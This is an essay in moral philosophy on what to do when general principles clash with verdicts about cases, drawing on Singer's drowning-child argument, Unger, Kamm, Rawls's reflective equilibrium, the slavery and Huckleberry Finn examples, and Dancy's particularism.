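# When Moral Principles and Verdicts About Cases Conflict

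## Two kinds of moral judgement and how they conflict

Moral reasoning draws on two kinds of judgement. A case verdict is a judgement that a particular act or outcome, real or imagined, is right, wrong, better or worse, such as the judgement that a driver did wrong by leaving the scene of an accident. A general principle is a claim about what matters morally across many cases, such as "harm to someone counts against an act". Nearly everyone holds judgements of both kinds, and sometimes they cannot all be true, because a principle that looks right implies a verdict that looks wrong. Philosophers disagree about which to give up when this happens, and arguments over abortion, charity and the treatment of animals often depend on the answer.

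### The shallow pond

Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, wrote one of the best-known examples in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a small child drowning in it. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes but do no other harm. Singer holds that the walker ought to wade in, and almost nobody disagrees. He reports that his ethics students predictably give this answer and brush aside his questions about ruined shoes and being late for work. Giving What We Can, an organisation that the essay helped to inspire, hosts the full text on its page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*.

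Singer treats the pond case as an application of the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He also offers a weaker version, which covers only very bad things that we can prevent without giving up anything morally significant. On Singer's view, even the weaker version implies that it is wrong for a well-off person to buy new clothes just to look well dressed, because they could have worn their old ones and sent the money to a relief fund. Most people judge otherwise, praising those who give to famine relief but not condemning those who don't.

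Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, reduces the puzzle to three claims that most people accept:

- Refusing to save the child in the pond is seriously wrong.
- Refusing to give money to famine relief is not seriously wrong.
- How conspicuous a person's suffering is makes no difference to whether others must help.

These three claims are logically consistent. Failing to rescue the child differs in dozens of ways from failing to give money, and someone can hold all three claims by identifying a difference that matters morally and is unrelated to conspicuousness. But such a difference is hard to find. Distance is the obvious candidate, but Singer replies that any principle of impartiality excludes it, so long as help can reach the distant person about as well as the near one. Another candidate is that millions of other people could give to famine relief, whereas the walker may be alone.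 Singer asks whether the walker would be less obliged to wade in after noticing other people at the pond doing nothing.

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, considers a longer list of differences, including urgency, the difference between an emergency and a chronic horror, and the difference between giving money and giving a service. He concludes that none of them, alone or combined, carries enough moral weight. He thinks we react differently because the drowning child's need is conspicuous and the distant child's is not. If he is right, the tension is real, because the only difference left to justify treating the two cases differently is one that most people think irrelevant.

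Each way of resolving the conflict has consequences that are hard to accept. Giving up the verdict on the pond means accepting that a person who lets a child drown to keep their clothes clean does nothing seriously wrong. Unger finds this position repellent and hardly discusses it. Giving up the claim about conspicuousness also has odd results. Unger observes that a nicely dressed man in trouble where nobody expects it tends to hold our attention, while a shabby man lying in a gloomy New York street does not, even when we see him clearly. If conspicuousness matters, the well-dressed man has the stronger claim to help.

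Anyone who gives up the verdict that donating to famine relief is optional would have to give away more money than first appears. Huemer points out that a woman who has already given away most of her income must still wade in if she passes another child drowning in a pond. So if failing to give is morally on a par with failing to wade in, she must still give, and the same reasoning applies after each donation until she has given away almost everything. Singer also denies that killing and letting die differ in themselves, and on that view her refusal to go on giving would be comparable to murder. This is not obviously easier to believe than the alternatives. Huemer notes that a sceptic might decline to choose and infer that judgements of this sort are too unreliable to settle anything.

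### Intuitions, and how general they are

People accept all three claims without first being argued into them. The usual word for this is intuition: its seeming to someone, before any reasoning, that a moral claim is true. Having an intuition is not yet believing, as Huemer illustrates from mathematics. The axiom that for every well-formed description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it seems right even to people who know that it is false. (Take the description "is not a member of itself". The set of everything that fits it would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.)

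Intuitions come at every level of generality. "She ought to save this child" concerns one act. "Other things being equal, one ought to keep one's promises" covers many acts, and "the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences" covers all of them. Huemer sorts intuitions into concrete, mid-level and abstract ones, but the boundaries are not sharp. For example, the judgement that it is not seriously wrong to refuse to give to famine relief concerns a whole type of act, so it could equally be called a modest principle.

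People move up and down this scale in ordinary moral argument, as Nye (2015), in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, shows with the example of abortion. Opponents of abortion appeal to the principle that killing innocent human beings is wrong. The philosopher Judith Thomson answered with a case in which you find your kidneys connected to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself at any time in the next nine months. If disconnecting seems permissible, the principle needs some qualification. Someone may then think that killing an innocent extraterrestrial with a mind just like ours would also be wrong, so perhaps the wrongness of killing doesn't depend on the victim being human. They may then look for a more general principle about harm from which the original one follows.

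In such disputes, the principles rest on intuition, as the verdicts about cases do. Singer does not derive his principle from anything more basic. He presents it as almost as uncontroversial as the claim that suffering and death from hunger are bad, and relies on his readers to see that it is true. Nye calls a principle "directly plausible" when it seems true considered by itself, apart from what it entails and what entails it. He avoids the word "intuition" only because philosophers have come to associate it with cases. Huemer observes that Singer and Unger rely on the intuition that distance and conspicuousness are irrelevant, even while they criticise other intuitions. So when a principle and a verdict clash, both seem true, and anyone who prefers one needs a reason to trust it more.

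### Unger and Kamm on trusting cases

Unger trusts the principle because he thinks our reactions to cases depend on the wrong things. He calls philosophers who try to preserve nearly all such reactions Preservationists. His own view, Liberationism, is that many reactions come from psychological habits unconnected with our deepest values, and that we should free ourselves from them.

He argues for this by comparing two cases. In one, a man who is not rich owns a vintage Mercedes, his single luxury. On a country road he meets a trespasser who has gashed his leg on barbed wire and will lose it unless someone drives him to a hospital. The blood would ruin the upholstery, at a cost of over $5,000. The owner drives off, and the trespasser loses the leg. In the other case, someone receives a letter from UNICEF, knows that a cheque for $100 would save over thirty children from dying soon, and throws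 the letter away. (This uses Unger's rough 1995 estimate of $3 per child. He warns that it may be too low and says that the exact figure makes no moral difference.) People condemn the man with the car and excuse the person with the letter. Yet helping the trespasser would have cost over fifty times as much and saved one leg rather than the lives of over thirty children, and the trespasser was an adult who was largely to blame for his own injury.

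Unger thinks conspicuousness explains the pattern. He also offers behavioural evidence that people think it acceptable not to give. He reports that in 1993 the US Committee for UNICEF sent appeals to over four million Americans with a better than average record of responding to charities, and that a little under 1% of recipients of each mailing gave anything. This is weak evidence, since people often fail to do what they believe they should, and his argument depends mainly on the comparison of cases.

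Unger then extends the attack to cases in which someone must harm one person to save others. He claims that some reactions to these cases follow the rules of a kind of naive physics. One rule is that, when serious loss will result, moving a person into an object is harder to justify than moving the object into the person. Another is that changing an object's speed is harder to justify than changing its direction. Few people would defend either rule as a moral principle once they saw it written down, and Unger calls such ideas silly.

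Unger's most striking evidence is a case with four options. A runaway trolley is heading towards six people. The agent can do nothing; divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill three; send a second, lighter trolley into its path, killing the two heavy passengers aboard; or use a remote control to roll a heavy man on skates in front of it, killing only him. Most of Unger's respondents approve of using the skater when all four options are available, but disapprove when he removes the option with the two passengers. Using the skater kills one person and saves six in both versions, and the removed option was worse than using him. At least one of the two reactions therefore seems to depend on something that should not matter.

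Singer, in a passage quoted in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, calls Unger's book the most serious challenge yet to the view that we must test moral theories against our intuitions. He also says that Unger found these reactions in most people, especially his students, so the evidence comes from informal soundings and not a controlled experiment. Even if the numbers are accurate, they show only that people's reactions change with the options they are given. Unger assumes that the longer list helps people to see clearly, but it might equally confuse them.

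Frances Kamm, the leading practitioner of the method that Unger attacks, makes roughly that argument. She compares his technique to framing, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In their experiment, as Nye recounts it, people chose a policy more often when they heard that it would save 200 people out of 600 than when they heard that 400 would die. If Unger changes people's minds by altering features of the context that he thinks are irrelevant, his results may be a framing effect, and people's original verdicts may be the sound ones.

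Kamm also has a positive defence. Voorhoeve, who interviewed her in 2003 about her case-based method, places her at the forefront of attempts to find principles that both explain and justify our verdicts. She varies an imagined case slightly, notes her verdict on each version, and looks for a principle that accounts for all the verdicts, which she warns may surprise readers. Once a principle fits, she asks in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) whether it expresses a plausible value or a plausible conception of what people are to one another. This gives her an answer to the charge of silliness. A rule about moving people into objects sounds absurd as physics, but it may be a clumsy description of something that does matter, such as the difference between using a person and failing to save one. This answer has to be tested rule by rule, and it is hard to see what value could underlie Unger's rule about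 speed and direction.

A further difficulty with the method is that the verdicts are Kamm's own. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Intricate Ethics*, a review of her book, describes her aim in most chapters as identifying principles that reflect her own moral intuitions. Kamm defends this openly. She believes that one person who thinks hard about her judgements and tries to justify their grounds achieves more than a survey does. Norcross replies, in *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality*, that it should at least make her hesitate if almost no one, including philosophers who broadly agree with her, shares the verdicts on which important steps of her argument depend. He seems right, because careful analysis can show what a verdict commits a person to, but it can't turn a verdict that hardly anyone else shares into strong evidence.

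### Reflective equilibrium

Unger keeps some case verdicts, including the one about the pond, and Kamm requires more of a principle than that it fit the verdicts. Most philosophers who think that either principles or case verdicts can be mistaken call their method reflective equilibrium. They adjust principles and verdicts to each other until the two fit. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), after setting out a forerunner in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951).

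The procedure starts by filtering verdicts. In 1951 Rawls admitted only "considered" judgements, which meant among other things that the person judging had looked into the facts, had nothing to gain from the answer, felt certain of it, and had not reached it by consciously applying a principle. The last condition keeps the test from being circular, since a verdict deduced from a principle cannot independently support that principle. The next step is to look for principles that would yield the same verdicts if someone applied them consistently.

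Moral principles seldom yield all of our verdicts about cases. Singer's principle fits the verdict that one must save a child drowning in a pond, but conflicts with the verdict that giving to famine relief is optional. One can respond by narrowing the principle, perhaps to a duty to rescue people close at hand, or by withdrawing the verdict. Either change may create new conflicts. Under the narrowed principle, someone who could save a distant child by pressing a button would have no duty to do so. Few people will accept this, so the principle needs changing again. One goes back and forth until principles and verdicts agree. Rawls called the result an equilibrium because the two then coincide, and reflective because one knows which principles one's judgements conform to and where those principles come from. He did not think it need be permanent, since a new case can always upset it.

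Someone who stops there has reached what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium. Norman Daniels, in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979), argued for including background theories as well, such as theories about the nature of persons or the role of morality in society. He wanted these theories to have some support independent of the verdicts they help to assess, because otherwise they would only restate those verdicts. In the case of the pond, a wide equilibrium might include the psychology of attention, the evidence on whether aid works, and a view of how much a person can be morally required to do.

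These steps do not fix how much weight each judgement gets. Suppose two people start with the same verdicts and the same attraction to Singer's principle. One drops the verdict on famine relief and begins to give away most of her salary, while the other qualifies the principle and keeps his money. Both can then adjust their other beliefs to fit and reach equilibrium. The wide version adds more considerations but also leaves the weighting open, since the two may disagree about how much a finding in psychology should count against a firm moral conviction. Huemer says that in practice philosophers weigh conflicting judgements by how strongly they are inclined to accept each, and then look for the coherent system that requires the least revision. He objects that strength of conviction is a poor guide on its own, because a bias can make a false judgement feel very strong.

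Unger complains that philosophers often do little more than utter the words "reflective equilibrium". Nye holds that verdicts about cases can suggest principles and clarify what they mean, but that a clash with such verdicts is never in itself a reason to reject a principle. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, argues by contrast that we are generally right to reject any summarising principle that conflicts with a strongly held verdict. The phrase "reflective equilibrium" alone settles little, because a person could follow either view while adjusting their beliefs with great care.

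### Four views about which judgements to trust

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*, trusted a few highly abstract axioms. One is that, from an impartial point of view, any one person's good is no more important than anyone else's.

Writing in Oxford in 1930, W. D. Ross preferred principles of middling generality, such as that we have duties to keep promises, show gratitude and avoid injuring others. These duties are "prima facie", meaning that each counts in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. When they conflict, Ross leaves the decision to judgement about the particular case. He thought that the main moral convictions of ordinary people were "knowledge from the start".

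Jonathan Dancy puts the verdict on the case first. He defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not need or rest on general principles, because whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the case. Rawls allows principles and verdicts to correct each other and gives neither automatic priority.

Nye groups Sidgwick with Ross because both ask whether a principle still seems true once we are clear about its content. In Nye's view, they differ mainly over how definite the surviving principles are. That seems a fair description of their method, but their practical results are far apart. Ross ends close to common-sense morality, while Sidgwick's axioms leave much more room to correct it. Revisionism here means the view that suitable general principles should usually override conflicting verdicts about cases, even if common morality must change a great deal. Singer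 and Unger are revisionists in practice. Huemer is one in theory, though he gives special weight to formal principles, which evaluate nothing themselves and only limit how evaluations may fit together.

### Biting the bullet, and two kinds of defeater

Philosophers say that people bite the bullet when they keep a principle and accept an implication of it that seems clearly wrong, as Singer does over famine relief. He answers the objection that he is revising morality too drastically by saying that the way people in fact judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is valid. He holds that the conclusion stands unless someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the argument. Many of his critics do reject the principle, because they find the conclusion incredible. Both responses are logically consistent, since a valid argument rules out only accepting the premises while denying the conclusion.

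To get beyond this stand-off, one side has to give the other a reason to drop a judgement that still seems true. Epistemologists call such a reason a defeater, and Huemer borrows their distinction between two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the judgement is false. Suppose a man has the intuition that incest is wrong even between consenting adults, but then finds it evident that consenting adults who harm nobody do nothing wrong. His new judgement directly opposes the old one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the judgement is reliable, but not evidence that it is false. If the same man learns that his intuition is a product of cultural or biological programming, he has a reason not to rely on it, but no evidence that incest is permissible.

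Huemer holds that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises, so for him a rebutting defeater must rest on some other moral intuition. An undercutting defeater can instead come from psychology, history or biology, so people who share few moral views could still make progress by asking which of their judgements have suspicious origins.

Facts about a moral judgement's origins rarely discredit it on their own, however. Nye points out that evolution may well explain why we think we have reason not to hit ourselves with hammers, but that this gives us no ground for doubting it, since the pain is obviously a good reason. Unger's argument about famine relief also needs a moral premise. It is a psychological fact that our reactions follow conspicuousness, but this discredits them only if conspicuousness is morally irrelevant, which is a moral claim and one of the three in dispute.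 Most people find that claim very plausible, so the argument has force. But someone who is surer that there is nothing seriously wrong in keeping the $100 can reject the claim and conclude that conspicuousness matters after all.

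## The slaveholder and Huckleberry Finn: which judgement corrects which

People still disagree about famine relief, so it is hard to tell from that example which kind of judgement goes wrong. Slavery is a better test because nearly everyone now agrees that its defenders were mistaken. Nye imagines a slaveholder whose verdicts about particular people are wrong and could be corrected by a general principle. Jonathan Bennett discusses Huckleberry Finn, who accepts the wrong principle and does the right thing only because he fails to act on it.

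### Nye's slaveholder

In *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, Nye describes a slaveholder whose intuitions about whom one may enslave follow race. If someone points this out, he may boast that he has finer moral discernment than the abolitionists. Nye would ask him what race is. Apart from the beliefs that people attach to it, it consists of superficial traits, such as skin colour and hair texture, that go with where a person's ancestors lived. Once he sees this, the slaveholder will find it hard to explain why race should matter. Nye expects him to fall back on a standard excuse of the time, that slaves were less intelligent. Thomas Jefferson answered that excuse in an 1809 letter, writing that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of anyone else's person or property.

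Particularists such as Dancy, who think that moral judgement can do without principles, advise people to consider many similar cases. Nye thinks this advice is good but insufficient. If one prejudice shapes all of the slaveholder's verdicts, he will judge further cases in the same way.

Nye's example is Mildred, a slave with a mild intellectual disability, whom the slaveholder beats severely for trivial reasons. He thinks that her lesser intellect weakens the case against causing her pain. Someone asks him to imagine Isaac Newton beating the slaveholder's own daughter, whose intellect is also less than Newton's. He is sure that this difference would not weaken the case against beating her. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile, but he may insist that his moral insight supports both. Even if he admits that he must give one up, he can't work out which by comparing the cases, since he may be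 too cold towards Mildred or too fond of his daughter. Nye thinks he needs to ask the general question of whether intellectual ability in itself, apart from any effect on how much a blow hurts, changes the strength of our reasons not to cause someone pain. It seems clear that it does not, so the slaveholder should drop his verdict about Mildred.

Nye also thinks that general claims of this kind are more obvious than their instances. He compares the claim that harm to someone counts against an act with the claim that harm to Kunta Kinte, the enslaved hero of the novel *Roots*, counts against enslaving him. Both are plausible, but the particular claim seems true because the general one is, since nothing about Kunta Kinte's case is special. A slaveholder with no sympathy for Kunta Kinte might come to accept the particular claim only by deriving it from the general one.

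Other philosophers recommend practical wisdom. Some think people acquire it by reading literature, others by imagining situations vividly or by developing traits such as courage and justice. Nye replies that people who disagree about slavery will also disagree about what makes someone wise. An abolitionist will recommend *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and dismiss as propaganda the proslavery novels written in response, and a defender of slavery will do the reverse. An undecided person could read both, but once she reached a conclusion, she would probably call the books against it distorting. Deferring to people of good character raises the same problem, since Aristotle, who gave philosophers the idea of practical wisdom, defended slavery.

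### Using a case to illustrate a principle or to refute it

Nye concludes from these examples that the ultimate test of a basic moral judgement is whether it falls under defensible principles. Principles are defensible if they belong to, or follow from, the set of fundamental principles that seems most plausible once we have clarified what each claims. A false principle can seem plausible, often because people have confused two ideas, and much of moral philosophy consists in removing such confusions. He therefore denies that a clash with verdicts about cases can refute a principle.

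Nye defends this restriction with the example of the slaveholder's great-grandfather, an English aristocrat who beats his peasants but is scrupulously courteous to other aristocrats. The aristocrat believes that we have weaker reasons not to beat someone who is not a gentleman. When he reflects that being a gentleman is a matter of parentage, education and manners, he finds it more evident that only the degree of harm matters. But he keeps his old principle because it fits many of his strongest verdicts, and Rawls allowed people to revise principles to fit verdicts as well as verdicts to fit principles. Nye thinks that philosophers do the same when they accept a less plausible principle because it fits more of their verdicts. He accuses Kamm of this because she holds that physical distance in itself affects our duty to help. Kamm defends the idea by observing that we are beings with a location,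 and Nye replies that a slaveholder could as easily defend his own principle by observing that we are beings with a colour.

But Nye uses cases himself. In one, a child is drowning near you and another is drowning across a stream, next to a stranger who walks away. Saving the nearer child ruins your $200 shoes, and saving the other as well would ruin your $200 jacket. Some people accept the principle that nobody has to do more, even at trivial cost, just because others are not doing their share. This implies that you may let the second child drown. Nye says the case shows that accepting the principle means treating a small unfairness to the rescuer as more important than a child's life, which makes the principle look petty in itself. He denies that he is rejecting it because it clashes with a verdict. He contrasts it with the principle that we must prevent serious harm when the cost is trivial,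 which conflicts with the verdict that famine relief is optional. He thinks that conflict shows the principle is demanding but leaves it looking as plausible as before.

This difference is real, but it may be hard to apply. A man who learns that he should give away most of his salary might say that he now understands what Singer's principle means and no longer finds it plausible. Nye would suspect him of self-serving rationalisation, and might be right, but the man's experience could be just like that of someone who thinks about the two drowning children. And if thinking about a case can make a principle so implausible that we give it up, then cases can overturn principles. Nye's restriction really excludes only bare verdicts, which come with no account of what is wrong with the principle. Excluding them is reasonable when a prejudice is likely, but less clearly so when someone has good grounds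 for trusting a verdict that they can't yet explain.

### Huck's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck does the right thing but can't explain why it is right. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses the episode in which Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is helping to take the property of a woman who never did him any harm. Jim says that he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will steal the children if he can't buy them. This horrifies Huck, who thinks of the children's owner, a man he doesn't know. He sets off for the shore in a canoe to turn Jim in, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had. When two men hunting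 for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck hesitates and says that he is white. He concludes that he has been weak and wicked.

Bennett points out that Huck has principles and arguments for turning Jim in, and nothing comparable for protecting him. Huck never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him. Jim's words simply take away Huck's will to turn him in. By "sympathy" Bennett means a feeling for someone, which is different from a judgement about what one ought to do. So Huck's principle does not conflict with his verdict about the case, which is also that he ought to turn Jim in. His moral judgements already fit together, so seeking reflective equilibrium among them would change little.

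Nye can say that a better principle supports what Huck did. Enslaving Jim again would harm him greatly, and Jim's ancestry does not weaken that reason against doing it. Bennett would accept much of this. He thinks Huck's basic trouble is that he can't or won't think abstractly. It never occurs to Huck that slavery might be wrong, or that nobody can steal a person because nobody can own one. Since the only morality he can imagine is the one he grew up with, he gives up morality altogether and resolves to do "whichever come handiest at the time". This will work well as long as he feels kindly, but Bennett thinks people need principles partly for the times when they are mean, depressed or angry. Nye can add that his method is for moral inquiry, and that how to act in the heat of the moment is a separate matter.

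But Huck was right without having any such principle, so the principle can explain why he was right but not how he got there. Reflecting on the principles he did have made things worse, because it kept giving him more reasons to paddle ashore. He even blames his earlier kindness to Jim on "my not thinking".

How much credit Huck deserves depends on what moved him. The discussion piece *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) takes Bennett's view to be that when sympathy triumphs over morality, irrationality also triumphs over reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues instead that Huck has come to see Jim as a person during their time together, and that this moves him, although he couldn't put it into words. If she is right, Huck was responding to the fact that made it right to protect Jim, and his feeling was a better guide than anything he could have said in its defence.

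Sympathy is not always a safe guide, and Bennett doesn't give it a "blank cheque". A mother may have to hand a sick, screaming child to a doctor despite her sympathy. He also thinks an Allied soldier in the Second World War would have been right not to let the horrors he saw turn him into a pacifist. But Bennett wants people to check their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experience of the First World War stopped him believing that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

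Bennett's other examples show what can happen without that check. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that their glory lay in having seen hundreds of corpses side by side and "remained decent fellows". Bennett takes this as evidence that Himmler felt sympathy and overrode it on principle. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards held that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. He thought any crime against God is infinitely bad, because God is infinitely excellent, and so deserves eternal torment. Nye could attack the premise that an offence is worse the more excellent its victim, which looks like the aristocrat's principle on a larger scale. Still, Bennett considers Edwards a first-rate philosopher, and Edwards defended the argument at length.

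Huck's sympathy was also limited. He felt for Jim, whom he knew, but not for Jim's children, whom he had never met, and he sided with their owner. This resembles the pattern Unger found in people's reactions to famine relief, and it suggests why sympathy would do little for Mildred, whose owner has none for her. Her owner's abstract view about intellect and pain can correct him because his prejudice has not affected it. Huck had learned both the principle and the verdict in Missouri, while his feeling for Jim came from their life on the raft. In these two cases, whether a judgement has a different source from the mistake seems to matter more than how general it is.

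### The argument from past moral error

Our own moral mistakes are harder to see than past ones such as slavery. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that we probably make many. People in the past were widely and confidently wrong about how to treat women, slaves, ethnic minorities, gay people, prisoners and animals, among others. By induction, we are probably making similar errors, including some about which we feel very confident. Beckstead adds that the old errors followed a pattern, so nobody could have escaped them by considering variations on the same case. This is close to Nye's complaint about the advice to consider more cases.

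Beckstead accepts that we probably make fewer errors than people in the past, but he has two replies to the objection that they went wrong mainly because they lacked factual information, of which we have far more. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people tend to reach moral judgements by unconscious emotional processes and justify them afterwards. If Haidt is right, someone who can no longer say that animals feel no pain will find another excuse. Available information also doesn't always reach people. Beckstead notes that typical Americans believe about 20% of the US government's budget goes on foreign aid and would like it to be about 10%, when the true figure is under 1%.

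He does not think philosophers are exempt either. Aristotle endorsed slavery, Heidegger was a Nazi, and Kant gave contorted arguments for atrocious opinions about women and children born outside marriage. But John Stuart Mill did much better on slavery and the position of women.

The argument gives us reason to doubt that our moral judgements in general are reliable. Nye makes the related point that we can't defend our unreflective responses by claiming that our society is more enlightened, if our only evidence for this is that its views match those responses. But the argument doesn't show which judgements we should distrust. Beckstead recommends giving more weight to background standards such as simplicity, and he treats intuitions about both general principles and cases as data that may contain errors.

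Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2022 that people who want their ethics to look good after future moral progress should choose a few principles they deeply believe and derive everything else from them. He argues that convenience, fashion and disgust distort many of our intuitions, and that people can scrutinize a few principles for years but cannot check thousands of separate verdicts for such distortions. He compares this with physics, where someone who knows the law of gravitation can predict unfamiliar cases much better than someone who relies on a feel for how things fall.

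Karnofsky's chosen principles are that everyone who can feel pleasure or suffering counts, and that we should compare benefits and harms by consistent weights. Together these imply that small benefits to enough individuals can outweigh any harm. He finds some of the results uncomfortable and does not fully endorse the system. He keeps separate personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his word, and in practice compromises between his principles and common sense.

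Karnofsky points to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, as evidence that the approach works. Bentham, who died in 1832, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. This record is impressive, but Bentham is only one man, and Karnofsky picked him knowing how things turned out. Edwards, Aristotle and Kant were systematic too. To show that systematic thinkers are usually ahead of their time, one would have to count the failures as well. Relying on a few principles is also risky. If one of them is wrong, everyone who derives their other views from it will be wrong about many things at once, and they can't check those views against measurements as a physicist checks predictions.

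Aristotle's defence of slavery shows how hard it can be to find the faulty principle. In the *Politics* he claims that some people can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, and that being ruled by someone who can deliberate is better for them as well as for their masters. The principle that people who can't deliberate need direction from people who can is not absurd, since most parents act on something like it with small children. Aristotle was badly wrong about who fitted the description and about what kind of rule it could justify. Clarifying the principle would help with the second mistake, but someone who sincerely believed that slaves could not deliberate might answer Nye's questions and still keep most of his views on slavery.

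### What changed minds about slavery

In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) argues from the history of American slavery that this happened on a large scale. White abolitionists used the methods that philosophers favour. They appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of human beings before God, but these settled nothing because people disputed how to apply them. Asking slaveholders to imagine being enslaved failed for similar reasons. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour abolition either, since many white abolitionists shared their opponents' racist, biblical and authoritarian premises.

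This bears on Nye, whose question about Newton and the slaveholder's daughter is an exercise in reversing positions. He can answer that he is describing how to find out what is right, not what will persuade people. The reply is fair where a slaveholder saw the point and ignored it. Jefferson, who wrote the sentence about Newton, owned slaves until he died in 1826. But the reply is weaker where both sides accepted the principle and disagreed about what it required, because an honest inquirer could not then have found the answer from the principle alone.

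The long delay before abolition also suggests that good principles were not enough. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, the Stoic philosopher Seneca called for masters to treat slaves as fellow humans but never suggested that slavery was so immoral that it should be abolished. For more than 1,500 years after him, with a few exceptions, philosophers, theologians and jurists devised formulas that allowed someone to be both a person and a thing. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the British campaign against the slave trade to a group that gathered in the late 1780s, in circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath.

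Anderson thinks that societies correct such errors partly by trying out new arrangements and seeing how they go, which she calls experiments in living. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour whose terms the freed people contested. She finds that their participation won them more freedom than many white abolitionists' a priori arguments would have, and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. They knew things about unfree work that their former owners and most abolitionists did not.

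An account of moral progress should not simply assume that the later view is better. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms because they had reduced a bias or learned from an experiment in living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better. This makes the argument less circular, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bias and whether an experiment went well, and defenders of slavery would have disputed both.

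Anderson's evidence shows at most that abstract argument was insufficient. It may still have been necessary, since the people who organised against slavery had to think it wrong first. Her remedy also depends on the victims being able to take part. Animals and people not yet born cannot contest how others treat them, so someone else has to speak for them and decide what to demand, relying on principles, sympathy, or both.

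## The borrowed book: the argument against relying on principles

Nye's reply to the slaveholder depends on the claim that harm to someone counts against an act in every case. Dancy distrusts such claims because he thinks whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the case.

Suppose you borrow a book from a friend, which normally gives you a reason to return it to her. Then you learn that she stole it from a library. Dancy holds that you now have no reason at all to give it back to her, though you may have a reason to take it to the library.

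Dancy means that you have no reason at all to return the book to the thief who lent it to you, not that the library's claim outweighs your reason. If the reason were only outweighed, Ross's kind of principle would still hold, since Ross held only that a duty such as keeping a promise always counts for something. One sign that Dancy is right about the book is that an outweighed reason usually leaves you owing something. If you miss lunch with a friend because you stopped to help at an accident, you owe her an explanation and perhaps another lunch. But you don't seem to owe the thief anything for taking the stolen book back to the library.

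A feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. Enjoying an activity is normally a reason to do it, but a sadist's pleasure in cruelty seems to make the cruelty worse. Dancy's example is a boy called Little Joe, who squashes worms in the rain for fun. Selim Berker collects such examples from Dancy's book *Moral Reasons* (1993) in a course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013). Berker notes that a utilitarian who thinks pleasure always counts in favour of an act will deny that Joe's pleasure makes his act worse. The utilitarian may add that we are condemning Joe's character and mistaking that for a judgement of his act. Berker thinks this strategy is plausible for only a few of Dancy's examples.

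### Holism about reasons

Dancy calls the general thesis holism about reasons. On this view, a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the other side. Chappell (2005) points out in *Ethics without Principles* that particularists must mean more than the folk wisdom that circumstances alter cases. Nearly everyone agrees that lying may be wrong today and right tomorrow. A utilitarian explains this by the different amounts of happiness that the two lies produce, while insisting that happiness itself always counts in favour. Holists deny that anything must always count on the same side, as happiness does for the utilitarian.

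Besides using examples, Dancy argues from other kinds of reason in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Ordinary reasons for action vary too. If something is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it as a protest. Dancy thinks it would be very strange if only moral reasons worked differently, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral.

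Berker doubts that holism about belief is as widely accepted as Dancy supposes. Some philosophers would say that the appearance of red is still a reason to believe the thing is red, but that your knowledge of the drug outweighs it. Berker also thinks the example may not be typical, because it is much harder to imagine a comparable switch in whatever gives us reason to believe that 1 + 2 = 3.

Dancy infers particularism from holism. Each of Ross's principles names a feature that is supposed to count the same way wherever it occurs. If reasons don't need to work like that, moral thought doesn't need such principles. Dancy also asks how anyone could discover one. Ross thought that we notice a feature counting in favour of one act and then see at once that it must count in favour everywhere. The usual explanation is that a feature matters in a case if it would decide the case were it the only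 relevant feature, and that this would be equally true in any other case. Dancy replies that this is trivially true of every feature, because the only relevant feature always decides the case. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the field.

This is a good objection to Ross's account of how we learn principles, but it is weaker against Nye. He thinks we find a principle plausible by considering what it claims about harm or race, so he doesn't need to derive it from a single case.

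### No true principles, or no need for them

Particularists have defended two claims. The first is that there are no true moral principles, or at least none that are substantial, finite and free of exceptions. The second, more cautious claim is that moral judgement does not depend on having a suitable supply of principles, whether or not some are true. Dancy began with something like the first claim and moved to the second, which he defends in *Ethics without Principles* (2004).

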